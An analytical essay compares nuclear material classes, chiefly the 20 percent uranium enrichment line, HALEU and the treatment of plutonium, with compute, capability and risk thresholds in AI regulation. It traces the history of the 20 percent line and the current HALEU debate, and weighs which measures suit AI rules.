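# Fissile-purity thresholds as a model for tiered AI capability thresholds

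## Purity grades, AI thresholds and the question of transfer

Governments and international inspectors classify uranium by its enrichment, the share of its atoms that are the isotope uranium-235. The rules get stricter as that share rises, and the best-known threshold is 20 percent. AI regulation has recently adopted similar tiers, each with a fixed set of duties. Legislators in the European Union and several US states set requirements for AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and leading AI companies have promised extra precautions for models that show certain dangerous abilities.

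How much of the nuclear practice carries over to AI thresholds depends on what a purity grade is and on which feature of an AI model is supposed to correspond to it. That correspondence is less settled than the comparison's popularity suggests.

### Uranium and its named grades

Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. Every uranium atom has 92 protons, but uranium-235 (U-235) has 143 neutrons and uranium-238 (U-238) has 146. The *Glossary* from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) explains that isotopes of an element behave the same in chemical reactions but differently in nuclear ones. U-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases energy and neutrons that split other nuclei. Mined uranium is only about 0.7 percent U-235, and nearly all the rest is U-238.

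Most power reactors need a higher share of U-235 than natural uranium contains. Ordinary chemistry does not readily separate U-235 from U-238, so enrichment plants use the small difference in their mass. The IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023) describes the usual method, which is to turn uranium into a gas and spin it in fast centrifuges. The heavier U-238 moves towards the wall, the lighter U-235 stays nearer the centre, and operators repeat the process until they reach the share they want.

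The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection that checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* divides enriched uranium into two classes. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20 percent U-235 by weight, and highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20 percent or more. Engineers and officials also use several other names within and around those classes.

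| Name | Share of U-235 | Typical use | Standing of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 0.7 percent | Feed for enrichment; fuel for Canadian CANDU reactors | IAEA class |
| Ordinary power-reactor fuel | 3 to 5 percent | Most commercial reactors | Common range within LEU |
| High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) | More than 5 and less than 20 percent | Most advanced reactors now in development | Fuel-supply term within LEU |
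| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20 percent or more | Naval reactors, nuclear weapons, some research reactors | IAEA class |
| Weapon-grade uranium | About 90 percent or more | Nuclear weapons | Customary label within HEU |

The US Department of Energy's *HALEU Frequently Asked Questions* gives the boundaries of HALEU. The department calls the band from 5 to 10 percent LEU+, so the part of HALEU with no other name runs from 10 percent to just under the HEU line. The IAEA's list of material types does not include weapon-grade uranium, which DFAT puts at over 90 percent, and it places stocks at 25 percent and 90 percent in the same type.

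Even a threshold as familiar as 20 percent enrichment can be worded imprecisely. The IAEA classes uranium at exactly 20 percent as highly enriched uranium (HEU), and so does the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium*. The US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025), however, describes low-enriched uranium (LEU) as "less than 20 percent" and HEU as "more than 20 percent", which leaves material at exactly 20 percent with no class. This gap is harmless in a public explainer but would do harm in a statute.

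"Reactor-grade" is properly a term for plutonium, but writers sometimes make the more serious mistake of contrasting it with weapon-grade uranium, which is 90 percent U-235. Plutonium is a different element, which forms inside reactors when U-238 captures neutrons, and its grades describe its mix of isotopes. The World Nuclear Association's *Plutonium*, a page from the industry's trade body, defines reactor-grade plutonium as containing 19 percent or more plutonium-240, which is typical of used fuel from power reactors. The two percentages also run in opposite directions, because a higher plutonium-240 figure marks the civil grade.

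The term "reactor-grade" is used loosely. The IAEA's introduction to uranium notes that people often call LEU enriched to below 5 percent "reactor-grade uranium". The label can also mislead about plutonium. The IAEA classifies material as "direct-use" if it could go into a nuclear explosive without transmutation or further enrichment. This category excludes LEU but covers HEU and all plutonium containing less than 80 percent plutonium-238, including reactor-grade plutonium.

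### Three kinds of AI threshold

AI developers train a model by running learning algorithms over very large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) list three things a threshold can be based on: training compute, what the model can do, and how much harm it is likely to cause.

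A compute threshold is a specified amount of training compute. Under Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models trained on more than 10^25 FLOP are classed as posing "systemic risk", and their providers face stricter requirements. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and impose different duties from the EU's. Those state laws define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model above that threshold, while in ordinary speech the phrase means one of the most capable models of its time. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but well below the one in the state laws.

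A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do, and testers have to establish whether a given model can do it. A company might decide, for example, that a model needs stronger security before release if it can give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues cite the Responsible Scaling Policy of the AI company Anthropic, which pairs specific capabilities with specific safety measures.

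A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a stated amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points. They found in 2024 that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits of this kind. Older industries do, including the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. The nuclear precedent therefore includes risk thresholds, which officials use to oversee reactor safety, as well as the purity grades used to safeguard uranium, which are based on a property of the material.

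Risk is the most direct measure of potential harm from AI, but it is also the hardest to estimate, and estimates remain highly unreliable. Developers can measure training compute easily and forecast it early, but Koessler and colleagues call it "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Capabilities track risk better, so the researchers recommend using compute as a first filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safety measures. Risk thresholds are then used to set the capability thresholds. Analysts model how a capability could lead to harm, find the capability at which risk would pass the acceptable level, and set the capability threshold there.

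Another reason to accept a measure as rough as compute is that developers can estimate it before a large training run, so a regulator can ask for a risk assessment before the run starts. Belfield points out that people often discover what a system can do only after its training or even its release, when someone may already have stolen or misused it.

### Training as enrichment

Several writers have drawn on nuclear history for AI policy, and some have directly compared the production of enriched uranium with that of AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) devotes an appendix to the analogy. Mining and milling produce a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which is then enriched into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. In AI, manufacturers turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes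 are long, difficult and expensive, and outsiders could in principle monitor them.

In this first version, chips take the place of yellowcake. A footnote corrects this. Chips process data, so Sastry and colleagues liken a single chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. The second version is better, and it suits their argument for tracking chips much as inspectors track nuclear equipment and material. Enrichment capacity has long been a focus of nonproliferation policy because it largely determines breakout time, the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon. Sastry and colleagues see an advantage for AI here, because each of the dual-use goods on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body that coordinates export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single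 company.

The appendix covers purity grades in much less detail. Sastry and colleagues compare low-enriched and highly enriched uranium to models "below or above some level of capability", but only in passing, and they do not specify which capability, how anyone would measure it or where the line would fall. Elsewhere in the appendix, they compare the level of enrichment to the number of operations a chip performs per watt. Purity therefore has two counterparts in the analogy, model capability and chip efficiency, and legislators have chosen a different quantity from both.

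If chips are centrifuges, training compute is most like the work an enrichment plant has done, and capability is most like the enrichment level of its product. The 20 percent line applies to the product, however much work went into making it, while a line at 10^25 FLOP applies to the work. This difference matters because, as Sastry and colleagues stress, better algorithms yield more capability from the same investment. A compute threshold is therefore less like a purity grade than it appears. A capability threshold is a closer match, but it has no agreed unit.

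The appendix notes other limits to the comparison. Enriched uranium has far fewer uses than a highly capable model. Chips are not radioactive, so border officers cannot detect them as they might detect nuclear material. Sastry and colleagues also observe that nuclear controls developed over decades, largely in response to crises, and became something of a patchwork.

In *AI and the A-bomb* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2024), Klyman and Piliero accept that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear technology and advanced chips for AI. They think the important similarities end there. They argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, but that no single capability or mode separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

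Their point about AI is sound, but they draw too sharp a line between peaceful and military nuclear material. They say reprocessing plutonium has no peaceful purpose, yet the World Nuclear Association describes plutonium being routinely recycled into fuel for power reactors, and HEU has long fuelled some research reactors. The 20 percent line marks uranium that calls for closer attention, whoever holds it, and has never separated peaceful uranium from military uranium. An AI threshold might be able to serve this more modest purpose.

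Belfield borrows institutions from nuclear governance, proposing an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA and an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, both supported by compute thresholds. He says the case weakens if compute stops driving progress, for instance because algorithms improve a great deal. Such an inspectorate would still need to be told which models to inspect, which again raises the question of grades.

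### Three things a purity line relies on

Several facts about uranium support a threshold such as 20 percent enrichment. Anyone drafting an AI threshold has to check separately whether each kind of support exists for AI, because a threshold can have one kind and lack another.

An inspector with the right instruments can measure enrichment from the sample itself, without relying on the owner's account of where the material came from. The measurement still needs a counting rule. The IAEA notes that enrichment can be stated by weight or by number of atoms, and that safeguards agreements count uranium-233 together with U-235. The choice between weight and atoms makes little difference, since U-238 is only about one percent heavier than U-235. Training compute, by contrast, is a fact about a model's history, and the evidence for it is mostly in the developer's records. Capability can be observed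 only through tests, and the results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's best performance.

Being able to measure a quantity doesn't by itself justify setting a threshold at one value rather than the next. Nuclear safeguards reclassify uranium from indirect-use to direct-use material at 20 percent enrichment, but whether the danger changes as abruptly depends on how officials chose that figure. Klyman and Piliero's objection does not settle the matter for AI, because a threshold need not cleanly separate good uses from bad ones if the danger rises steeply enough somewhere to justify different treatment on either side. Whether it does, or whether AI's power grows smoothly with scale, is an empirical question.

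LEU can be stored for many years and stays below the HEU threshold unless someone enriches it further, which takes specialised plant that inspectors know to look for. HEU can also be blended down with natural uranium or LEU to make HALEU, according to the US Department of Energy. A model is easier to alter. Klyman and Piliero note that fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new data, can cheaply remove a model's guardrails. Copying is an even harder problem. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the product of an enormous training run without needing the data center that performed it. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel for the release of weights, since knowledge of weapon design has often not been enough for a state to build a weapon. An inspector's accounts can also reveal that uranium has left a store, whereas copying a model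 leaves the original in place.

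## What the nuclear lines mark and how they were chosen

The 20 percent line began in 1954 as a limit on American exports of research-reactor fuel. The official who proposed it attached a second limit on how much of the fuel any one country could hold, but this limit disappeared within a few years. Diplomats kept citing 20 percent in the argument over Iran's nuclear programme and at the Nuclear Security Summits that began in 2010, although its origin had become obscure. Brown and Glaser recovered the history in 2016 in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*. The line was at best partly a finding of physics that lawyers then wrote into rules.

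### A directive without a number

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers should contribute uranium and other fissionable material to a new international agency for peaceful use. The speech, known as Atoms for Peace, broke with the Truman administration's policy of preserving the American monopoly on atomic weapons for as long as possible. Brown and Glaser find mixed motives behind it. The government wanted to calm public fear of the atom at home and to look less warlike abroad. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could spare enriched uranium more easily than the Soviet Union could, so equal donations would slow Soviet weapons production more than American. The government had a commercial motive too, since a country that bought an American research reactor might come back for a power reactor. The Soviet foreign minister,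 Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in May 1954 that the spread of power reactors would increase the amount of material available for weapons.

In August 1954 the National Security Council turned the speech into policy. Its directive, NSC 5431, recommended that the United States support research reactors abroad and supply their fuel, on condition that the fuel was "of less than weapons grade". Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, responded in a memorandum that there had been "no official determination" of the range of enrichment that counted as weapon quality. He therefore had to supply a limit himself.

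Hafstad had information from the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos that uranium enriched to 10 percent was unsuitable for any practical weapon. The answer was less clear above that level, where, according to the memorandum, "no definite upper limit can be set". He therefore considered uranium of up to 10 percent "safe in any quantity". He considered uranium between 10 and 20 percent to be of no weapons significance only if the total in any one country stayed below a cap, which fell as enrichment rose. He recommended no exports above 20 percent. According to Brown and Glaser's reconstruction, the underlying principle was that no foreign country should receive enough material for a single nuclear explosive.

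Safety alone would have made 10 percent the natural limit, but higher enrichment improves a reactor's performance. It allows a more compact core and a denser flow of neutrons, which is what a research reactor is for. Officials therefore had an incentive to pick the highest enrichment that would not spread nuclear weapons, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*. American research reactors ran on weapon-grade fuel, which officials did not intend to export. Hafstad estimated that a foreign reactor on 20 percent fuel would need somewhat more U-235 than its American counterpart, and that this "should not result in large sacrifice in cost or usefulness".

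Brown and Glaser tentatively conclude that Hafstad chose 20 percent to preserve reactor performance and used the cap to offset the extra risk. He claimed only that building a weapon within the cap would take extraordinary ingenuity, not that it would be impossible. The 10 percent figure in the memorandum is thus a technical judgment, while the 20 percent figure is a compromise that makes sense only together with the cap.

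### How the cap disappeared

Hafstad based his cap on the expectation that most customers would want very low-power reactors or small experimental assemblies. He thought most of the material could be supplied at 10 percent or less. On that basis, he suggested that a modest first allocation would serve "three to perhaps fifty" reactors.

American vendors sold customers the larger reactors they wanted, modelled on the Materials Testing Reactor in Idaho, and Brazil, Germany and Denmark all had one running by 1958. Many buyers preferred fuel at the permitted maximum. The physicist Alvin Weinberg told the 1955 Atoms for Peace conference that sample 20 percent fuel elements of the type intended for foreign countries had already been tested in American reactors. Even one of the larger reactors made the cap hard to stay under once its operators had refuelled it and stored the spent fuel on site.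 Countries with several facilities under construction, such as Germany and Japan, would soon have passed it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials says that the first exports complied with Hafstad's recommendation, so the cap seems to have been a working rule for a short time, until reactor programmes outgrew it.

In 1958 the United States also dropped the enrichment limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium. The cap no longer made sense, because at that enrichment it would have allowed a country too little fuel to run a research reactor of useful size. HEU became the standard fuel for American-supplied research reactors, and operators converted most of the existing ones from LEU to HEU. The Soviet Union did much the same. Both governments used research reactors to build alliances, according to the International Panel, and between them they sent reactors with weapon-grade fuel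 to about forty states without nuclear weapons.

So for about twenty years the 20 percent line did not restrain American exports. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, made proliferation a political issue again. In 1978 the United States set up a programme to develop low-enriched fuels so that civilian research reactors, especially those in states without nuclear weapons, could stop using HEU. In 1980 the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study led by the IAEA, recommended reducing the enrichment of research-reactor fuel, preferably to 20 percent or less. Its final report described that level as "a fully adequate isotopic barrier to weapons usability" and said this was internationally recognised.

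Hafstad had called uranium enriched to 10 percent safe in any quantity, but had accepted 20 percent only with a cap on the amount. Brown and Glaser note that the planners of the 1978 programme did not consider this cap. The IAEA's present classes also leave it out, defining all uranium enriched below 20 percent as indirect-use material. Brown and Glaser describe the 1954 analysis as "not entirely consistent" with that definition.

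They report no new technical finding between 1954 and 1980 that would explain the change. A more likely explanation, which they do not offer, is that officials had begun comparing 20 percent fuel with something different. In 1954 they compared it with 10 percent fuel or with no exports, so it looked like a risk that needed an offsetting condition. By 1980 they were comparing it with weapon-grade fuel that was already in dozens of countries, so it looked like a great improvement. The 20 percent figure had started as the most an exporter could tolerate and became the goal of a clean-up, which was easier to promote without listing reservations.

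The revived line has still been useful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States and Russia launched a joint effort to convert the HEU reactors they had exported to fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the limit. By 2016, governments planned to end civilian use of HEU worldwide by 2035. For this purpose, agreement on which fuels to eliminate matters more than whether danger begins at exactly 20 percent. Agreement on the line did not guarantee action, however. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the United States and nearly two dozen other countries promised in 2016 to consolidate their HEU, curtail its civil use and report their inventories, but only two had released what they had promised.

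This history gives drafters of AI rules a reason to write down what a figure assumes. Hafstad's number survived because it was short and easy to check, but his condition was lost because it depended on keeping count of every country's holdings and was awkward for exporters. If a compute threshold has side conditions, such as one on how widely a developer releases a model, another legislature could likewise copy the number without them.

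### The dispute over HALEU

The 10 to 20 percent band that Hafstad wanted to cap is now used for HALEU, the fuel that most advanced reactor designs propose, according to the National Academies' *Merits and Viability of Different Nuclear Fuel Cycles and Technology Options* (2023). Energy Central's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* attributes HALEU's appeal to higher power levels and longer fuel life, which improve a reactor's economics. Better performance is again the reason for raising enrichment towards the 20 percent line, as it was in 1954.

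*The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, by Scott Kemp, Edwin Lyman, Mark Deinert, Richard Garwin and Frank von Hippel, appeared in *Science* in June 2024. It argued that governments had promoted HALEU without carefully considering what its wide adoption would mean for proliferation and terrorism. It urged Congress to keep reactor fuel enrichment below 10 to 12 percent, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA Administrator responds to Science story on weaponizable HALEU*. That would put the limit for power-reactor fuel close to the level Hafstad had called safe in any quantity.

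Their argument is about warning time. The present classes assume that LEU needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors a chance to notice. Kemp and colleagues contend that uranium in the upper part of the HALEU range may not need that step. A country could then legally build up a stock of it as reactor fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group where Lyman works, quotes their conclusion that this would eliminate "the sharp distinction between peaceful and nonpeaceful nuclear programs" and leave such countries "only days away from a bomb".

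Kemp and colleagues wanted Congress to get an assessment of how practical such a weapon would be from experts at the US nuclear-weapon laboratories, who have access to classified knowledge. They also asked for an independent review of the laboratories' conclusions, because the laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which promotes HALEU as a fuel.

The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, answered in an open letter that September. It wrote that research reactors around the world had used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse, thanks to inspections, material accounting and physical protection. It objected that Kemp and colleagues had judged the material by a theoretical criterion and overlooked the engineering difficulty of making a weapon from it, which might be impossible to overcome for some kinds of reactor fuel. It called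 the "days away" line inflammatory. It also complained that the article prejudged the proposed review by naming the limit that the review was supposed to test.

The 60-year record is evidence, but it comes from research reactors, and the proposal concerns power reactors. Lyman (2025), in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, points out that most new reactor projects outside the conventional water-cooled type need very large amounts of HALEU. Hafstad's cap was a limit on amount. A good record with small stocks cannot show that large ones would be equally safe, though it is some evidence that the inspectors did their work well.

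Differing definitions of HALEU confuse the exchange further. The society's letter uses the Energy Department's wide definition, while Lyman and the International Panel start at 10 percent. A reader could easily think the dispute covers the society's whole range, but the proposed limit would not affect the lower part. Industry has begun to produce that part, LEU+, commercially. World Nuclear News' *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production* (2026) describes the first cylinder from a plant in New Mexico, which has been licensed to enrich up to 10 percent since September 2025.

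The society has a better case on who may move a line. It argued that the IAEA, working with many governments, had established the existing definitions, and that the United States should not redefine "weapons-usable" on its own. Safeguards depend on inspectors and states using the same classes, and a purely American class would complicate that. But the society exaggerates when it describes the international community, in its letter, as having carefully weighed the risks at every level of enrichment. The 20 percent figure first appeared in an American memorandum about American exports, with a condition that the international definition lacks. A shared line may deserve protection because it is shared, but that does not show that it is in the right place.

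Kemp and colleagues replied in *Nuclear News* in November 2024. In January 2025 Jill Hruby published a response in *Science*. She then led the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons stockpile and nonproliferation. She read all sides as wanting a risk evaluation, and said that her agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies. Her statement, as posted by NNSA (2025), lists four factors that such an evaluation has to consider: the type of reactor and the enrichment, quantity and form of the fuel. The 20 percent line takes only enrichment into account. Hruby added that most of the earlier government studies were classified, so the public argument has gone on without much of the relevant evidence.

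The administration changed within weeks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported at the time that the study was still expected to go ahead, but the National Academies had not published it as of early December 2026.

#### Guarding the fuel instead of lowering the line

In a 2025 paper, Lyman instead proposes leaving the enrichment limit where it is and guarding large stocks of HALEU as strictly as HEU. Security rules in the United States and abroad sort nuclear material into categories by type and quantity. Category I carries the strictest protection, and HALEU never enters it, however much a site holds. Lyman accepts that HALEU weapons would probably be less efficient than HEU weapons, and he cites public reports in which US national laboratories describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. He argues that beyond a certain amount, HALEU is about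 as attractive to a thief or a government as Category I material and should have comparable protection.

Like Hafstad's earlier idea, his proposal treats a grade that is tolerable in small amounts as intolerable in large ones. Hafstad would have capped what a country could own, while Lyman would let an owner keep any amount but attach heavier duties to a large stock.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil nuclear sites, has since proposed a change that goes part of the way. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a draft rule of June 2026, revises the protection of Category II material, the middle category and the highest that HALEU can reach. The existing rules for it date from 1979. After September 2001 the NRC ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. The only licensed holders of Category II amounts at that time were non-power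 reactors, and the NRC recorded the measures each had taken in individual letters. It never developed additional measures for the whole category. Protection for the middle tier fell behind that of the other two because so few sites were in it, and HALEU-fuelled reactors are now about to fill it. An AI law with a tier that no current model occupies could have the same problem.

The draft would require sites with Category II material to provide "prompt" detection of theft, instead of the "early" detection required under the old standard. Sites would also have to keep the material in a controlled area, delay any bulk theft and use several layers of defence. The NRC says the draft would close a regulatory gap, give licensees more flexibility and help bring new reactors into service.

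The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacks the draft as a whole, mainly for letting plant owners cut their armed guards, but calls the HALEU provision a "bright spot". The group reads the provision as the NRC recognising that HALEU is more dangerous than people had assumed. The commission's own explanation is more guarded. It cites changes in the threat since 1979 and protection "commensurate to the attractiveness of the material", which falls well short of accepting the argument in *Science*. The draft also does not give Lyman what he asked for, because HALEU would remain in Category II.

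Public comment on the security rule closed on July 27, 2026. At the end of October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a measure on the use of government test data in licence applications as the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the president's 2025 order to reform it. The security rule was therefore still pending, and no final version had appeared by early December.

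Deployment is going ahead before either the study or the rule is finished. World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) covers a third round of government allocations in July, for a nuclear-powered Mars mission and a small reactor for the US Air Force. In August the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, criticised the Energy Department for failing to document whether it was doing enough to expand commercial production of LEU and HALEU. Every contract and reactor design that assumes fuel just under 20 percent makes it harder to lower the limit, whatever the experts conclude about the risk.

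### Plutonium, where the grade makes no difference

The IAEA sorts nuclear material by element and subdivides only uranium by enrichment. It treats all plutonium as one material type.

The IAEA's direct-use class includes both civil and military plutonium, even when the plutonium is in mixed-oxide fuel, which combines plutonium and uranium oxides for use in reactors, or still inside spent fuel. The isotope mixture varies continuously between batches, and the IAEA could have adopted a boundary based on it, such as the one the World Nuclear Association gives for reactor-grade plutonium.

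Plutonium that is at least 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope that engineers use as a heat source in spacecraft, is exempt from the direct-use class. This exemption is narrow. Ordinary civil plutonium contains far less plutonium-238, so no owner of spent fuel could claim the exemption on the basis of a slightly favourable measurement. The IAEA glossary still classes exempt plutonium as "special fissionable material", the legal term for the most closely controlled substances, if it contains any plutonium-239.

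Low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is enriched to below 20 percent, is also under safeguards. Inspectors classify uranium differently once it reaches 20 percent, but they inspect it either way.

The effective kilogram, the agency's accounting unit, also treats the two elements differently. It counts plutonium by weight alone, whatever its isotopes. For most uranium, it multiplies the weight by a factor that rises steeply but smoothly with enrichment, with no step at 20 percent. The IAEA uses the unit to decide, among other things, which sites count as full nuclear facilities. The agency therefore applies both a sliding scale and a sharp line at 20 percent to enrichment, for different purposes.

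Inspectors do make one important distinction, between plutonium in spent fuel and separated plutonium. Plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with fission products, the radioactive remains of split atoms, and would take more time and effort to turn into weapon components. The IAEA therefore divides direct-use material into irradiated and unirradiated, which lets it set priorities without ranking plutonium by grade.

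A line based on plutonium grade would have had some advantages. Isotope mixtures can be measured, and a class that includes almost all plutonium gives little help in deciding which stocks to watch first. Treating all plutonium alike also puts civil owners in the same class as weapons programmes, which matters to a sizeable industry. China, France, India, Japan and Russia are among the countries that reprocess spent fuel to recover material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

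Advocates of recycling can argue for a more relaxed view of civil plutonium without relying on its grade. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) maintains that reprocessing in the United States would not help other nations get the bomb, because past proliferators overwhelmingly got their material by other means and America's rivals already reprocess. It also argues that burning the recovered elements in a reactor destroys material that would otherwise need safeguards for as long as it stayed in storage. These claims could all be true even if every batch of civil plutonium were usable in a weapon, so they give no reason to draw a line between the grades.

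The IAEA's glossary states the uniform rule without defending it, so the motive can only be inferred. Under the rule, no government can cite an official lower grade of plutonium to present its stock as harmless. People readily drew that conclusion about uranium, which does have a lower class. Within 26 years, the wording went from "only under a cap" to "a fully adequate isotopic barrier". An official class called "reactor-grade plutonium" would have invited the same conclusion even sooner, because the name suggests a peaceful purpose.

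The uranium line is one of two precedents that nuclear practice offers someone drafting AI thresholds. Officials negotiated it as a compromise between usefulness and risk, and it works as long as they remember that material just below it was acceptable only under certain conditions. Compute thresholds appear to be compromises of the same kind. The EU's threshold and the American states' differ by a factor of ten, which would be odd if either marked a natural boundary, and no legislature has shown that a model just under its threshold is safe.

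The nuclear regime drew no line between grades of plutonium, and an AI rule can do the same. If the worry is that a model could give a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, the rule can impose the same duties on every model that gives such help, whatever its size or training compute, and offer no grade with lighter duties for developers to claim. Any exemption would then need to be as far from the ordinary case as the exemption for plutonium that is 80 percent plutonium-238.

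## Choosing the quantity a threshold measures

Anyone drafting an AI threshold must first choose what to measure. California's legislature chose training compute and revenue, and set out how officials should judge that choice. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Department of Technology quotes on its website, directs the department to review the law's main definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027.

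The definition of "frontier model" sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

### Five tests for a measure

The department has to consider whether developers can tell before training if a definition covers them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Under the law, these are aims, so a definition can fall short on one and still be valid.

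*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group of experts wrote at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, explains why it matters whether a threshold's quantity can be known early, measured by an agreed method, and verified by outsiders. A developer that knows early that a rule applies can prepare, and some duties depend on this. A company can hardly follow a rule about handling training data if it learns only after release that the rule applied. Disagreement about how to measure the quantity stalls the rule. Verification matters because a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and the working group cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning of this.

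The quantity also has to track harm, so that higher values generally go with greater danger. A rule based on the first letter of a developer's name would be predictable, simple and easy to check, but useless because the letter is unrelated to danger. California's law addresses this indirectly by directing the department to keep the definition aimed at models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". That standard concerns how advanced a model is, which may not match how dangerous it is.

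The uranium example suggests a fifth test: whether the quantity is a property of the object itself. Uranium keeps its enrichment level when someone sells or steals it, and an inspector can measure that level without knowing who owns the material. Revenue is a property of the company, so the same model could fall under the rules for a large frontier developer at one company but not at another.

### Six candidates compared

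Two of the candidates are kinds of test. Benchmarks are standardised and give each model a score. Dangerous-capability tests check for one particular harmful ability, often by having experts in the field probe the model at length.

| Quantity | Known before training? | Simple? | Verifiable by outsiders? | Belongs to the object? | Tracks harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | Yes: the plant operator aims for a chosen level | Yes: one percentage and a short counting rule | Yes: an inspector can measure a sample | Yes: it is a property of the material | Partly: quantity and form also matter |
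| Training compute | Yes: developers estimate it when they plan a run | Mostly: one number, but experts dispute what to include | Partly: cloud providers could check it, but regulators rely on developers' figures | No: it describes how the model was made | Weakly: through several loose correlations |
| Benchmark results | No: developers can only forecast them | Partly: clear scores, but many competing tests | Mostly: anyone with access can rerun a public test | Partly: the score also depends on the test | Partly: a general score can miss a narrow danger |
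| Dangerous-capability tests | No: developers can only forecast them | No: they need expert judgement | Partly: outsiders need access and expertise | Partly: results depend on how testers work | Fairly well: they look for the harmful ability itself |
| Estimated risk | Roughly: early estimates are possible | No: it needs scenarios, models and judgement | Partly: outsiders can examine the assumptions | No: it also depends on attackers and defences | Yes in principle, though estimates are unreliable |
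| Developer revenue | Mostly: the previous year's figure decides | Yes: one figure from the accounts | Yes: auditors can check the accounts | No: it belongs to the company | Poorly: small companies can build risky models |

Enrichment tracks harm best, but only in part. The dispute over HALEU is largely about how much of it a country or site holds, which the enrichment percentage doesn't measure. Inspectors can accept this omission because they also weigh the material. The percentage is valuable mainly because it is so easy to check.

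The AI measures that do well on California's three tests are the worst at tracking harm. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes the same trade-off. Regulators can measure training compute reliably, but it may be a poor proxy for risk. Statistics on how people use a released model could track risk well but may be hard to collect. If the department applied only the three tests, it would always favour compute and revenue over measures more closely tied to harm.

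#### Why capability is hard to reduce to a number

Enrichment is a single number, so an inspector can rank any two samples. AI capability has many dimensions, so two models can't always be ranked. One may write excellent code but know little biology, while the other knows biology well but codes poorly. Someone drafting AI thresholds can average a model's scores across these areas or set a separate threshold for each danger.

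*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes the first approach. It counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of benchmarks are at most a year behind the best. This definition stays current as AI improves, but it makes a developer's status depend on what its rivals release. The paper also acknowledges that some systems, such as those trained on certain kinds of data, might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly overall.

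AI companies generally set separate thresholds and describe them in words. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which sets its "High" threshold at capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". Two honest testers could disagree about whether a model has reached that threshold, even if they used the same elicitation methods, while two laboratories measuring a uranium sample would have much less room to disagree. The company also approved its own account of how each capability could lead to harm, and the evaluators gave it only 25 percent for outside validation of that account.

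#### Who can check

Experts disagree about whether training compute or capability test results are easier for outsiders to verify. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) puts compute higher on verifiability in a first-pass ranking of eleven metrics. The California working group leaned toward capability tests, observing that outsiders can rerun a test, whereas checking compute may require watching the developer's computers.

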